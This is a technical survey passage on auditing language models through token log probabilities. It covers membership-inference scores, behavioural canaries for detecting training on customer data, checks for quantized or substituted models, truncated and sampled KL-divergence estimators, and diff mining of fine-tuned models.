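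A low probability doesn't always mean that a token is surprising. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.2, that token might be its first choice among many or a distant second to an obvious favourite. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, therefore normalized each token's log probability before selecting the lowest k%:

score = [log p(x) − μ] / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log p for tokens sampled from the model's next-token distribution. In the 100,003-token example, μ is −0.80 and σ is 0.73. The most probable token scores 0.6, the third scores −2.1 and a tail token scores −27. The vocabulary tail hardly affects μ, because μ is weighted by probability, but a tail token that occurs in the text still gets an extreme score. The score is even more extreme when the model is confident. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and another has nearly all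 the rest, σ is only 0.22, and a token with probability 10⁻⁹ scores about −95.

Zhang and colleagues reported AUCs 6.2 to 10.5 points higher than those of Min-K% on WikiMIA, but the benchmark turned out to be flawed. Its training texts were articles from before 2017 and its unseen texts described events from 2023 onwards, so the two groups differed in subject and vocabulary. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a classifier based only on word counts, without access to any language model, identified 94.7% of the training texts with a 5% false-positive rate, far better than any published attack.

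Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test with the Pythia models, whose developers had published the order of the training data. They took a model partway through training and compared texts it had already seen with texts it would see later. Because the order was random, the two groups should differ only in whether the model had seen them, and classifiers based on word counts did no better than chance at telling them apart. None of the six attacks beat chance either, at any of five model sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, Min-K% and Min-K%++ both had an AUC of 0.489. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed a very small effect.

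### From scores to accusations

Even a score that works needs a threshold before it can support an accusation. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, set the threshold by comparing each document with documents known to be outside the training data. They divide a document into chunks, compute several scores for each chunk, such as its perplexity and Min-K%, and combine them with weights learned from documents of known status. Then they convert the combined score into a rank:

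p-value = (1 + number of unseen chunks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unseen chunks)

Using ranks limits the effect of extreme tokens. When a chunk is compared with 999 unseen chunks, its p-value is between 0.001 and 1, however extreme its score.

The next step scores the document by averaging cot(π · p-value) over its chunks. This gives extreme chunks more influence again, because the evidence of training may lie in only a few passages. The function is about 318 at a p-value of 0.001, zero at 0.5 and −318 at 0.999. A document with one chunk at 0.001 and seven at 0.5 scores about 40, while averaging the p-values would barely distinguish it from an unseen document. But a chunk full of garbled characters could rank below every unseen chunk and get a p-value of exactly 1, where the function is infinitely negative. Niu and colleagues prevent this by clipping the p-values away from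 0 and 1. If they clipped at 0.001 and 0.999, one garbled chunk could still cancel out one chunk of strong evidence.

Finally, they rank the document's score against those of a separate set of unseen documents, which gives a p-value for the document as a whole. They choose which documents to flag using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false accusations. With 99 comparison documents, no p-value can be below 0.01, so an auditor who tests 100 documents and allows 10% false accusations will flag either at least ten documents or none.

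These guarantees require that the comparison documents be interchangeable with the unseen documents under suspicion. Niu and colleagues prove that a departure from this condition of δ in total variation raises the error limits by at most δ. The condition is hard to meet in practice. One of their four case studies compares books published up to 2021 with books from 2023, so it risks the same problem as WikiMIA.

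### How reliable the tests are now

In the most informative recent experiment, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a model with public training data. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into the training data. The reference model came from the developer's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

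The table shows results for 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once during this stage and neither document had appeared in its earlier training. The "surprise" score is log p(x) − μ, averaged over all tokens.

| Score | AUC | Inserted documents caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.519 | 1.6% or less |
| Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.6% or less |
| Min-K%++ | 0.559 | 1.6% or less |
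| Surprise | 0.566 | 1.6% or less |
| Average log ratio to the reference | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Log ratio combined with Min-K% | 0.816 | 5.0% |
| Log ratio divided by its standard error | 0.778 | 8.8% |

The tests were close to useless without a reference model. The surprise score did at least as well as Min-K%++ without selecting any tokens, which suggests that the benefit of Min-K%++ comes from adjusting for each position rather than from concentrating on the least likely tokens, though the difference is too small to be sure. Selecting improbable tokens did help when a reference model corrected for their difficulty, with the addition of Min-K% raising the AUC from 0.767 to 0.816.

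Training on a document once raised its log-likelihood by an average of only 0.0221 nats per token, or 2.2 nats over 100 tokens. The garbled character in the 100-token example has a log ratio of −9.21, enough to cancel the average increase over about 417 tokens.

Dividing by the standard error reduces this problem, because a document whose log ratio depends on a few extreme tokens also has a large standard error. In the 100-token example, the average log ratio of −0.043 is less than half a standard error from zero. Banaei and colleagues more than doubled the detection rate by making this adjustment. They also excluded random-token and model-written texts from the comparison group, because the unstable, extreme scores of those texts would have largely determined the threshold.

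However, extreme tokens are probably not the main obstacle for long documents. Variation between tokens accounted for 45% of the variance between pairs in short Wikipedia and StackExchange texts, but only 9% in arXiv papers. Most of the remaining variation was between documents. Scoring a paper beyond its first 4,096 tokens barely raised the AUC, so robust averaging over tokens is unlikely to make the test reliable for a single long paper.

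The choice of comparison documents had a larger effect. ArXiv papers that were never inserted still gained 0.042 nats per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Inserted papers gained only 0.023 nats per token over their partners. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 uninserted arXiv papers with uninserted StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. With properly matched documents, 13 pairs were enough to detect the use of a collection 80% of the time.

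These figures are for one small model and an unusually good reference. When the only reference was the published checkpoint from before this training stage, the AUC fell to 0.603 and the collection test needed 87 pairs. Repetition makes detection easier, and the test detected 79% of arXiv papers that the model had seen eight times.

### Behavioural canaries

Training-data tests check for text that a model has partly memorized. Reinforcement learning often changes a model's habits without making it memorize anything, so Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, plant a habit instead. To find out whether a company trains on its customers' documents despite promising not to, an auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, asks questions about them, and gives better feedback when the answer includes an odd phrase, such as a string of eleven capital letters. If the company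 uses the documents in training, the model may learn to associate the marker with the phrase.

The trained model still seldom writes the phrase, so the auditor measures the phrase's log probability at a fixed point in a prepared answer, once with the marker in the document and once without. On a question-answering dataset, the log probability was about 0.08 nats higher with the marker, averaged over many documents, which makes the phrase about 8% more likely.

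Detecting such a small change by counting outputs would be impractical. If the phrase has a probability of one in a million without the marker, the auditor would need about 1,200 occurrences in each condition to distinguish an 8% increase from chance at two standard errors. That would take roughly 1.2 billion answers with the marker and as many without. Log probabilities give the difference for each document directly. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats between documents, about 160 documents would give the same precision.

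This measurement depends entirely on improbable tokens, so a probability-weighted measure would miss it. With a weight of one in a million, a log ratio of 0.08 contributes less than a ten-millionth of a nat. The measurement is more trustworthy than a typical log ratio in the vocabulary tail because the auditor chose the phrase in advance and compares its likelihood in the same model with and without the marker. If accidents of training made the phrase's tokens too likely or too unlikely in general, the error would affect both likelihoods and mostly cancel out.

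Chen and colleagues trained 100 models on each of two datasets, half with the documents and half without. When 1% of the training examples carried the canary, the audit of the question-answering models had an AUC of 0.756 and caught 67% of violations at a 10% false-positive rate, though the interval for the detection rate was wide, from 33% to 77%. The signal nearly disappeared when only 0.1% of examples carried the canary. Auditing with a more traditional canary, a random string of ten tokens placed in the documents, gave an AUC of 0.54, which is consistent with chance.

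A real audit still faces two obstacles. Chen and colleagues set their detection threshold using 50 models they knew were compliant, but an outside auditor has no such collection of the company's models. The method also needs the log probability of a phrase the model is unlikely to write. Services that return only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens would usually omit the phrase's tokens, and the auditor would have to go back to counting.

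### Quantized and substituted models

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run but slightly changes its probabilities. To measure this change, developers run the original and quantized models over the same text and compute KL(original‖quantized) at each position. This can detect differences that comparing the two models' log-likelihoods would miss, because KL divergences are never negative and so can't cancel across a text the way positive and negative log ratios can.

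When KL is computed exactly at each position, the vocabulary tail has little influence, but outlier positions can still distort the average. The table shows three hypothetical quantized models, each tested at 10,000 positions and each with a mean KL of 0.02 nats.

| Model | KL at each position | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 everywhere | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
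| B | 0.001 at 9,800 positions, 0.951 at 200 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| C | 0.01 at 9,995 positions, 20.01 at 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 20.01 |

Model A differs slightly from the original everywhere, and users might never notice. Model B is almost identical to the original except at one position in 50, where it differs substantially. Model C fails completely at five positions. If the original gives the next token a probability close to 1, a KL of 20 nats means that the quantized model gives that token a probability of about two in a billion, so it will almost certainly write something else. In a response of 2,000 tokens, this would happen about once, and everything after the wrong token could change.

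The mean can't distinguish these models, so developers often also report the median, high percentiles and the maximum. Even the 99th percentile doesn't reveal the failures in model C. The maximum reveals them, but it is a poor basis for ranking models because it depends on a single position and tends to rise as the test gets longer. It is more useful for finding positions that someone should read.

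A customer of a commercial service may want to know whether the company has quantized its model or replaced it with a cheaper one. If the original model's parameters are public, the customer can run that model locally and compare its log probabilities with those the service returns. If the parameters are secret, the customer can only look for changes over time, as in the log-probability tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues.

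The service returns only the most probable tokens, so a token can drop off the list. Leaving out such tokens would hide some of the largest changes. If a token had a probability of 0.30 in the original model and the least probable token on the service's list has a probability of 0.001, the missing token's log ratio is at least 5.7. Using that minimum keeps most of the evidence without guessing the missing probability.

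An honest service can also produce outliers. When Yu and colleagues ran the same mixture-of-experts model in two programs, log probabilities differed by as much as 10.47 nats, so a single huge difference is weak evidence that a service has replaced such a model with another. A fairer test would be to run the genuine model several times with different software and batch sizes, and check whether the service's results fall outside the range of those runs.

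### What robust summaries discard

Clipping, medians and quantiles reduce the influence of extreme values, but an extreme value can be the evidence an auditor is looking for. For example, the two models might agree on 99 tokens of a second 100-token text, while the remaining token is part of a password that the audited model has memorized. That token has a probability of 0.5 under p and 10⁻⁹ under q. The table compares this text with the one containing the garbled character.

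| Summary of the log ratios | Garbled character | Memorized password |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.043 | 0.200 |
| Mean after raising log probabilities below −20 to −20 | 0.050 | 0.193 |
| Median | 0.050 | 0 |
| Most extreme value | −9.21 | 20.03 |

Clipping each token's log probability before subtracting works well in both cases because it removes the difference between two negligible probabilities but keeps nearly all of the difference when only one of them is negligible. Clipping the log ratios instead would be worse. With limits of −5 and 5, the garbled character would still cancel out the other 99 tokens, and the password's contribution would shrink by three quarters. To remove isolated junk, the floor also has to apply to individual tokens, whereas the model maps apply it to whole texts.

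The median ignores the size of any change that affects fewer than half the positions. It gives the right answer for the garbled character but misses the password. It would also miss most of the changes reinforcement learning made to the Qwen models in *Sparse but Critical*, where the divergence was concentrated in a small minority of positions.

High quantiles keep some information about rare disagreements, but they don't show where these occur or how large they get beyond the chosen quantile. Unlike a mean, a quantile also can't be used to calculate the total for the text. An auditor who reports quantiles should therefore keep the value for each position and the surrounding text.

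Normalizing by the spread of the next-token distribution doesn't limit extreme values. If both models are confident about a different token, with σ at 0.22, the garbled character's difference of 9.2 nats becomes a difference of about 42 in normalized scores. Normalization instead removes the effect of the text's overall predictability. Suppose the original model divides its probability equally among 10 tokens, and a badly quantized version divides it equally among 1,000, including the same 10. For any of those 10 tokens, log p(x) − μ is zero in both models, although the token has become 100 times less likely. This helps in a training-data test, where the difficulty of the text is only a nuisance, but in a quantization check it would hide the damage.

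## Truncating or sampling the vocabulary

Auditors often have to work with only part of a next-token distribution, because commercial services return just a few of the most probable tokens and full distributions take up too much storage. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, estimate that saving Llama 3's probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes. Researchers either keep only the most probable tokens or draw a few tokens at random. Keeping the most probable tokens removes the vocabulary tail along with its noise, but some ways of doing this give badly wrong estimates. Random draws can give estimates that are right on average, but they add sampling error.

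### Rules for choosing tokens

Three truncation rules are common:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. (This "p" has nothing to do with the audited model.)
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as probable as the most probable token. Contrastive decoding uses this rule with a fraction of one tenth, and Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning uses it with e⁻¹³.

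The table shows how many tokens each rule keeps in three contexts.

| Context | Top-k, k = 16 | Top-p at 0.95 | Min-p at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token has a probability of 0.999 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| The 100,003-token example | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 tokens have a probability of 0.001 each | 16 | 950 | 1,000 |

Top-k includes 13 arbitrary tail tokens in the 100,003-token example, and in the last context it omits 984 tokens that are just as probable as the ones it keeps. It has the advantage of using the same amount of storage at every position. Top-p and min-p adapt to the context, but top-p is sensitive to its threshold. With a threshold of 0.99999, top-p would keep 90,000 tail tokens in the 100,003-token example.

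### Dropping, rescaling or pooling the rest

Let S be the set of retained tokens, with a total probability of P in the audited model and Q in the reference model. There are three ways to treat the truncated tokens:

- Drop them and add up p(x) · log[p(x)/q(x)] over S alone.
- Renormalize, which means dividing the retained probabilities by P and Q so that they sum to one, and then computing the KL divergence.
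- Pool them in a residual bucket, an artificial token with probability 1 − P in one model and 1 − Q in the other. This adds (1 − P) · log[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)] to the sum over S.

All three work well in the 100,003-token example if S contains the three plausible tokens. Each gives 0.0268 nats, against a true divergence of 0.0269. But suppose the audited model has become less decisive than the reference model:

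| Token | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 others combined | 0.30 | 0.15 |

If p gives each of the other tokens exactly twice the probability that q does, the true KL(p‖q) is 0.072 nats. Summing over only A and B gives −0.136 nats, which is impossible for a KL divergence. The sum is negative because p gives both tokens less probability than q does, and the tokens to which p gives more are left out. Renormalizing over A and B gives 0.0002 nats, because A is about 2.5 times as probable as B in both models. Combining the other tokens into a residual bucket gives the correct 0.072 nats.

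### What the bucket loses

The bucket isn't always exact. Its error is the term α · KL_tail in the formula from Dasgupta and colleagues, which follows from the definition of KL. For a truncated token x, write p(x) = (1 − P) · p_T(x) and q(x) = (1 − Q) · q_T(x), where p_T and q_T are the models' distributions over the truncated tokens alone, rescaled to sum to one. The token's log ratio then splits in two:

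log[p(x)/q(x)] = log[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)] + log[p_T(x)/q_T(x)]

Multiply both sides by p(x) and add up over the truncated tokens. The first part becomes the bucket's term, and the second becomes (1 − P) · KL(p_T‖q_T). Adding the terms for the retained tokens gives

KL(p‖q) = bucketed KL + (1 − P) · KL(p_T‖q_T)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the bucketed value is never higher than the true one. In the 100,003-token example, it is too low by only 0.000083 nats.

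The loss is usually small when 1 − P is small, but *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that this isn't guaranteed. Suppose p's bucket consists of one token with probability 10⁻⁴, to which q gives 10⁻³⁰, and q's bucket has the same total probability, spread over other tokens. The bucket's term is then zero, but the loss is 0.006 nats. Losing such an unreliable term may even help in an audit.

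Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Select*, split the bucketed value further:

bucketed KL = KL between (P, 1 − P) and (Q, 1 − Q) + P · KL(p_S‖q_S)

Here p_S and q_S are the renormalized distributions over the retained tokens S. Renormalizing keeps only KL(p_S‖q_S), so it ignores any change in how often the model picks a token outside S.

### Evidence from training

These errors are more harmful in training, because a model can exploit them. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ResOPD*, derive the gradient for a student that minimizes KL(student‖teacher) with the truncated tokens dropped. The gradient for each truncated token's logit is

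−p(x) · (P + the sum over S)

where p is the student. When student and teacher agree perfectly, the sum over S is zero, but the gradient is still −p(x) · P. Training would therefore raise the logits of all the truncated tokens and spoil a perfect student.

Dropping tokens from KL(teacher‖student) causes the opposite error. Anshumann and colleagues show that the student minimizing the truncated loss gives no probability to the dropped tokens and scales up the others. If the retained tokens have 90% of the teacher's probability, a token with 0.45 in the teacher gets 0.50 in the student. This student's loss is 0.9 · log 0.9, or −0.095 nats, which is lower than the zero loss of a perfect copy of the teacher.

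Renormalizing gives the truncated tokens' logits no gradient, so nothing directly stops their total probability from growing. When Huang and Wei trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the renormalized top 16 tokens of a stronger teacher, the student's total probability for tokens outside the teacher's top 16 rose to about 0.6, and it scored 68.8% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. With a residual bucket, that probability stayed close to zero and the score was 77.9%. The bucket helped much less when the student and teacher were already similar.

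*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the student's top tokens and a bucket. It reports that removing the bucket lowered performance, even though the bucket contributed little to the total KL.

### Which model should choose the tokens

A bucket also hides which token changed, so the choice of S matters. In the earlier example, the reference model q begins a refusal with probability 0.30, and the audited model p does so with probability one in a million. Suppose two other openings have probabilities of 0.419 and 0.280 in q and about 0.599 and 0.400 in p, and the remaining 0.001 is an identical tail in both models. The table shows the bucketed divergences for different retained sets.

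| Retained tokens | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| p's top two | 0.351 | 1.468 |
| q's top two | 0.357 | 3.534 |
| Union of the two sets | 0.357 | 3.534 |
| Whole vocabulary | 0.357 | 3.534 |

If p alone chooses the tokens, the refusal token falls into the bucket. An auditor would learn that p has lost about 30% of q's probability outside the retained set, but not on which tokens. The bucket also hides how completely p has suppressed the refusal token, because the ordinary tail tokens keep p's total in the bucket at about 0.001. The computed KL(q‖p) is therefore less than half its true value, while KL(p‖q) is almost unaffected.

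Choosing by q fixes this example but fails in the opposite case, when the audited model has acquired an opening that the reference model almost never uses. The new token then falls into the bucket, and KL(p‖q) is 1.468 nats instead of 3.534. The union of both models' top tokens handles both cases and contains at most 2k tokens. It is the best default for an audit, although it still omits a token whose probability has risen from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. It also requires both models' probabilities for every token in the union, which many commercial services don't provide.

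For training, Miao and colleagues compute both full distributions, then keep the tokens for which the gradient of KL(student‖teacher) is largest. The gradient is p(x) · (log ratio − KL), where p(x) is the student's probability for token x. In all six experiments, this method beat training on the student's renormalized top-k tokens. With a 4-billion-parameter student, average math accuracy was 43.2%, against 41.3% for top-k and 41.6% for the full vocabulary. But the gradient is tiny for a token the student has almost eliminated, so the method would miss the refusal token.

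### TIKE

*Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses truncation to estimate a KL(p‖q) penalty in reinforcement learning. Its estimator, TIKE, sums p(x) times the log ratio over the model's own top 8 or 16 tokens and drops the rest. It then multiplies the sum by the drawn token's importance weight, because an older version of the model generated the text.

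The weight adds noise without changing the average at each position, because the sum doesn't depend on which token the older model drew and the weight averages 1 over the possible draws. The weight also doesn't correct the mix of contexts, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

Truncating saves a lot of memory, though. For 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each, Qwen2.5's full distributions take up 37 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, while the top 16 tokens take about 4 megabytes. Training steps took 6.9% longer with k = 16 than with the k3 estimator.

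TIKE also improved the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics. Averaged over four runs, accuracy was 1.0 to 3.5 points higher than with k3 on three competition tests. Results with a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. With k = 16, TIKE scored 2.5 points higher than k3 on AIME24 but 2.1 points lower on AIME25. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of truncation, because k3 also has the wrong gradient when used in the loss. Comparing TIKE with the exact KL penalty would have been a better test.

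The argument for dropping the tail is that it contributes negligibly to the divergence. Wang and colleagues checked this by computing the exact divergence at about 30,000 positions in text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows the results after 90 training steps.

| Tokens retained | Their average total probability | Average absolute error in KL | 95th percentile of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
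| 16 | 0.876 | 0.0124 | 0.0411 |
| 64 | 0.921 | 0.0081 | 0.0272 |
| 256 | 0.948 | 0.0052 | 0.0171 |

The claim holds where the model is confident but is doubtful elsewhere. At the 39% of positions where the top 16 tokens had at least 99% of the probability, the average error was 0.0006 nats. But an error of 0.0124 nats would be nearly half the total divergence in the 100,003-token example, and keeping 16 times as many tokens reduced the average error by only 58%.

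Most of the probability that TIKE drops probably belongs to ordinary alternatives rather than the vocabulary tail. The tokens outside the top 16 held 12.4% of the probability on average, whereas tokens with probabilities below one in a million held only 0.196% in Phi-4-mini. Putting the dropped tokens in a single bucket would have kept their total probability and required one extra number per position.

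Dropping improbable tokens also gives the model an incentive to move probability out of the retained set. Wang and colleagues mention this risk and suggest always retaining the drawn token too. The first 90 steps showed no sign of such a shift, and confident positions became slightly more common. But the penalty's strength was only 0.001, a fiftieth of the weakest Shah and colleagues tested, so it could hardly have moved the model far in any direction.

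### Thirty-one tokens and a bucket

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MoL for LLMs*, use a residual bucket to preserve a model's general abilities while it learns a specialist subject. The model trains on medical text with the ordinary next-token objective. On general text, it mainly minimizes KL(p‖q), where q is the model before training. At each position, the method keeps q's 31 most probable tokens and pools the rest in a bucket, which leaves 32 probabilities per model instead of more than 150,000.

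Because q determines which tokens are kept separate, any unusual token that gains probability in p ends up in the bucket. Suppose the bucket has a total probability of 0.001 in q, and p now gives 0.10 to a token with probability 10⁻⁸ in q. The bucket's term is 0.47 nats, whereas the full calculation gives 1.61 nats for the same tokens. The bucket's term would also be 0.47 nats if the token were a reasonable alternative with probability 0.0005 in q. The method therefore penalises unexpected tokens without distinguishing plausible ones from absurd ones.

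Qwen3-8B trained with the KL penalty on equal amounts of medical and general text scored 84.4% on MATH-500 without written reasoning, close to its original 85.4%. When Chen and colleagues replaced the penalty with the ordinary objective, the score fell to 66.0%. They didn't compare the bucket with the full vocabulary, so these results are evidence for the penalty but not for the truncation.

### Drawing tokens at random

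Sampling avoids the bias of truncation because every token has some chance of inclusion. Anshumann and colleagues use it to store a teacher's predictions for later distillation. Their method has four steps at each position:

1. Compute the teacher's full next-token distribution, t.
2. Draw 50 tokens, with repeats allowed, from a proposal distribution g. They make g proportional to t raised to some power.
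3. Give each draw a corrective weight of t(x)/g(x), add up the weights of repeated tokens, and rescale the totals to sum to one.
4. Store the result and train the student to match it.

The simplest choice is g = t, which makes all the weights equal. A token's stored probability is then the number of times it came up in the 50 draws, divided by 50. A token with a probability of one in a million comes up at about one position in 20,000, where its stored probability is 0.02. That is 20,000 times too high, but the average over many positions is correct. The 50 draws contain about 12 different tokens on average, and each takes 3 bytes to store.

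Anshumann and colleagues used a teacher with 3 billion parameters to train students with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. The table shows each student's loss on text, in nats per token, and its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The last column shows the angle between each method's gradient and the gradient from full distillation, measured on one batch.

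| Method | Different tokens per position | Loss | Calibration error | Gradient angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | – | 2.81 | 0.4–1.2% | – |
| Top-k, rest dropped | 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% | 58° |
| Top-k, rest dropped | 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% | 48° |
| Top-k, rest dropped | 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% | 30° |
| Top-k with a residual bucket | 50 | 2.77 | 0.4% | – |
| Random draws | 12 | 2.75 | 0.8% | 4° |
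| Full distribution | all | 2.75 | 0.7% | 0° |

Twelve random tokens worked as well as the full distribution, and better than the 300 most probable tokens. Students trained on the top 12 tokens had a higher loss than students trained without distillation, and they were overconfident, as the theory predicts. The results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter student of Llama 3 8B, which had a calibration error of 4.7% with the top 12 tokens and 0.2% with either 12 random tokens or the full distribution. The damage was less clear on tests of language understanding, where even the top 12 tokens gave a better average score than no distillation (56.6 against 55.6).

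Results were similar when the proposal distribution used t raised to any power between 0.8 and 1.2, but training diverged when the proposal was uniform over the vocabulary. With uniform sampling, nearly all the draws come from the vocabulary tail, and the rare draw of a plausible token has a very large weight.

An auditor can't simply copy this method. The random errors at individual positions cancel out over billions of training tokens, but an audit may concern a single prompt, where 50 draws would miss a token with probability 0.01 about 60% of the time. The sampled distribution also preserves the average gradient but not the value of the KL divergence, because even an exact copy of the teacher differs from a random sample of the teacher's tokens. With one draw per position in the 100,003-token example, such a copy would appear to diverge by 0.80 nats on average. To estimate the divergence,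 an auditor should instead average the log ratios of the drawn tokens.

### Combining exact sums with draws

One can also compute the probable tokens' contribution exactly and sample only the rest. The bucketed KL is too low by (1 − P) · KL(p_T‖q_T), which can be estimated from a drawn token. If the token in the text is outside S, Huang and Wei add its log ratio minus the bucket's log ratio; otherwise they add nothing. The result is unbiased when the text is sampled from p. In the 100,003-token example, its standard deviation is 0.017 nats, compared with 0.035 for k3 and 0.22 for k1.

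Drawing separately from the truncated tokens at every position is even more precise. *EMA Policy Gradient* adds one such draw to the exact sum over the top k tokens. Draws made in proportion to p's probabilities all have the same weight, 1 − P, as *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes for a similar estimator. With a weight of 0.0001 and a bucket for the total, the standard deviation in the 100,003-token example falls to about 0.00015 nats.

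The correction doesn't always help much. In a simulation in *EMA Policy Gradient*, plain truncation gave more accurate gradients than the unbiased estimator until the sample was large enough for bias to matter more than noise. In Huang and Wei's experiments, adding the correction to the bucket raised average math accuracy by 0.8 points for one student model and 0.03 for another.

Yang, Xing and colleagues found a larger benefit. Even when the retained tokens had 98.4% of the probability, a text of 30,000 tokens contained 460 to 470 draws from outside the set. Without a bucket, each of these draws causes a sudden jump in the gradient. Yang and colleagues include the bucket's gradient at every position, so the draws correct only for differences within the bucket. With both the bucket and the draws, their student averaged 50.1% on four mathematics tests, compared with 45.7% with the draws alone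 and 48.2% with the bucket alone. The text for these runs came from top-p and top-k sampling, which breaks the condition for an unbiased estimate, but the method still scored higher than the version without a bucket when they removed these filters.

### Drawing from both models

Draws from p never include the tokens that p has dropped. An auditor can instead draw from the mixture m = ½p + ½q by flipping a fair coin to choose the model for each draw. To estimate KL(p‖q), the auditor averages the log ratio log(p(x)/q(x)) over the draws, weighting each by p(x)/m(x). The same draws can be used to estimate KL(q‖p) by reversing the sign of the log ratio and using the weight q(x)/m(x). No weight can exceed 2, because m(x) is at least half of either model's probability.

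When one token has a probability of 0.01 in q and one in a million in p, with all other tokens in proportion, KL(q‖p) is 0.082 nats. Reducing the standard error to 10% of that value takes about 126 million draws from p, because the rare token has a weight of 10,000 when it appears. It takes about 25,000 draws from the mixture, or 12,500 from q. The mixture needs twice as many draws as q, the ideal choice, but the auditor doesn't have to know in advance which model gives the token more probability.

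The method also works for whole texts if the coin flip chooses which model writes the entire text. The weight is then the text's probability under one model divided by the average of its probabilities under both. This weight can't exceed 2, however long the text is. But the log ratio is still unbounded, so a text that has almost no probability under q can still dominate an estimate of KL(p‖q).

Mixture sampling needs enough draws to find the tokens that matter. The chance of missing a token of probability π in n draws is (1 − π)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−nπ). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/π draws, and measuring its frequency to within 10% takes about 100/π. If only one model produces the token, its probability in the mixture is half what that model assigns, so both numbers double.

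| Token's probability in the model that produces it | Draws from that model to see it once | Draws from the mixture to see it once | Draws from the mixture to measure its frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 600 | 20,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 60,000 | 2 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 6 million | 200 million |

The mixture offers no advantage for tokens that are rare in both models. If the full distributions are available, reading such a token's probability directly takes far less computation than sampling until the token appears.

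### Comparing the methods

The table compares ways to estimate KL(p‖q) at a single position. "Variance" refers only to the randomness of the next token and excludes variation from the auditor's choice of contexts, which affects every method.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Values stored per model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted sum over the whole vocabulary | None | None | One per vocabulary entry, at least briefly | Which tokens p has suppressed, if the auditor ranks tokens by their terms |
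| Top-k, rest dropped | Either direction, and the result can be negative | None | k | All changes outside the retained set |
| Top-k, renormalized | Usually too low | None | k | Probability moving into or out of the retained set |
| Union of both top-k sets, with a bucket | Too low by (1 − P) · KL(p_T‖q_T) | None | At most 2k + 1 | Changes among tokens outside both sets |
| Log ratios of tokens from p | None | High | 1 per draw | Tokens that p rarely produces |
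| Weighted log ratios of tokens from the mixture | None | Moderate, with weights of at most 2 | 1 per draw | Tokens that are rare in both models |
| Top-k and a bucket, with a draw from the rest | None | Low, unless the truncated tokens have extreme log ratios | k + 2 | Individual truncated tokens that no draw includes |

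## What improbable tokens reveal about fine-tuning

Tokens that are rare in both models barely affect any of these estimates, yet they can be good evidence of what a model has learned. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on documents about cakes. The probability of "cake" in the middle of a football report might then rise from one in a billion to one in a million, which is still far too low for the model to mention cakes. But if the token's probability rises in thousands of unrelated contexts, an auditor can tell what the training was about.

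Auditors can look for such changes by ranking tokens according to how much their logits rose, or by amplifying the difference between the two models until it shows up in generated text.

### Counting tokens that keep rising

Diff Mining, the method from Kocher and colleagues, ranks tokens in four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
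2. In each context, subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and list the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. Count how many of the 30,000 lists include each token.
4. Report the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

Because the ranking ignores probability, most of the 100 largest increases in a single context could come from rounding or accidents of training. Counting across contexts helps because such accidents often differ from one to the next.

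Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, about as many as Llama 3's, and fine-tuning changes every logit by a random amount in every context. Suppose it also raises "chocolate" everywhere by two standard deviations of that random change. In any one context, "chocolate" has only a 12% chance of being among the 100 tokens whose logits rise most, and nearly all the tokens in that list are there by chance. Over 30,000 contexts, though, "chocolate" appears in about 3,700 lists, while a token with no systematic shift appears in about 23. Even a shift of half a standard deviation would put a token in more than 100 lists. Real contexts from the same text are not independent, so real counts vary more than in this example, but the gap is large enough to allow for that.

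Kocher and colleagues examined a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes. The logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. The logit of "Applied", which has no obvious connection to baking, rose in 20,179 contexts, by an average of 0.67.

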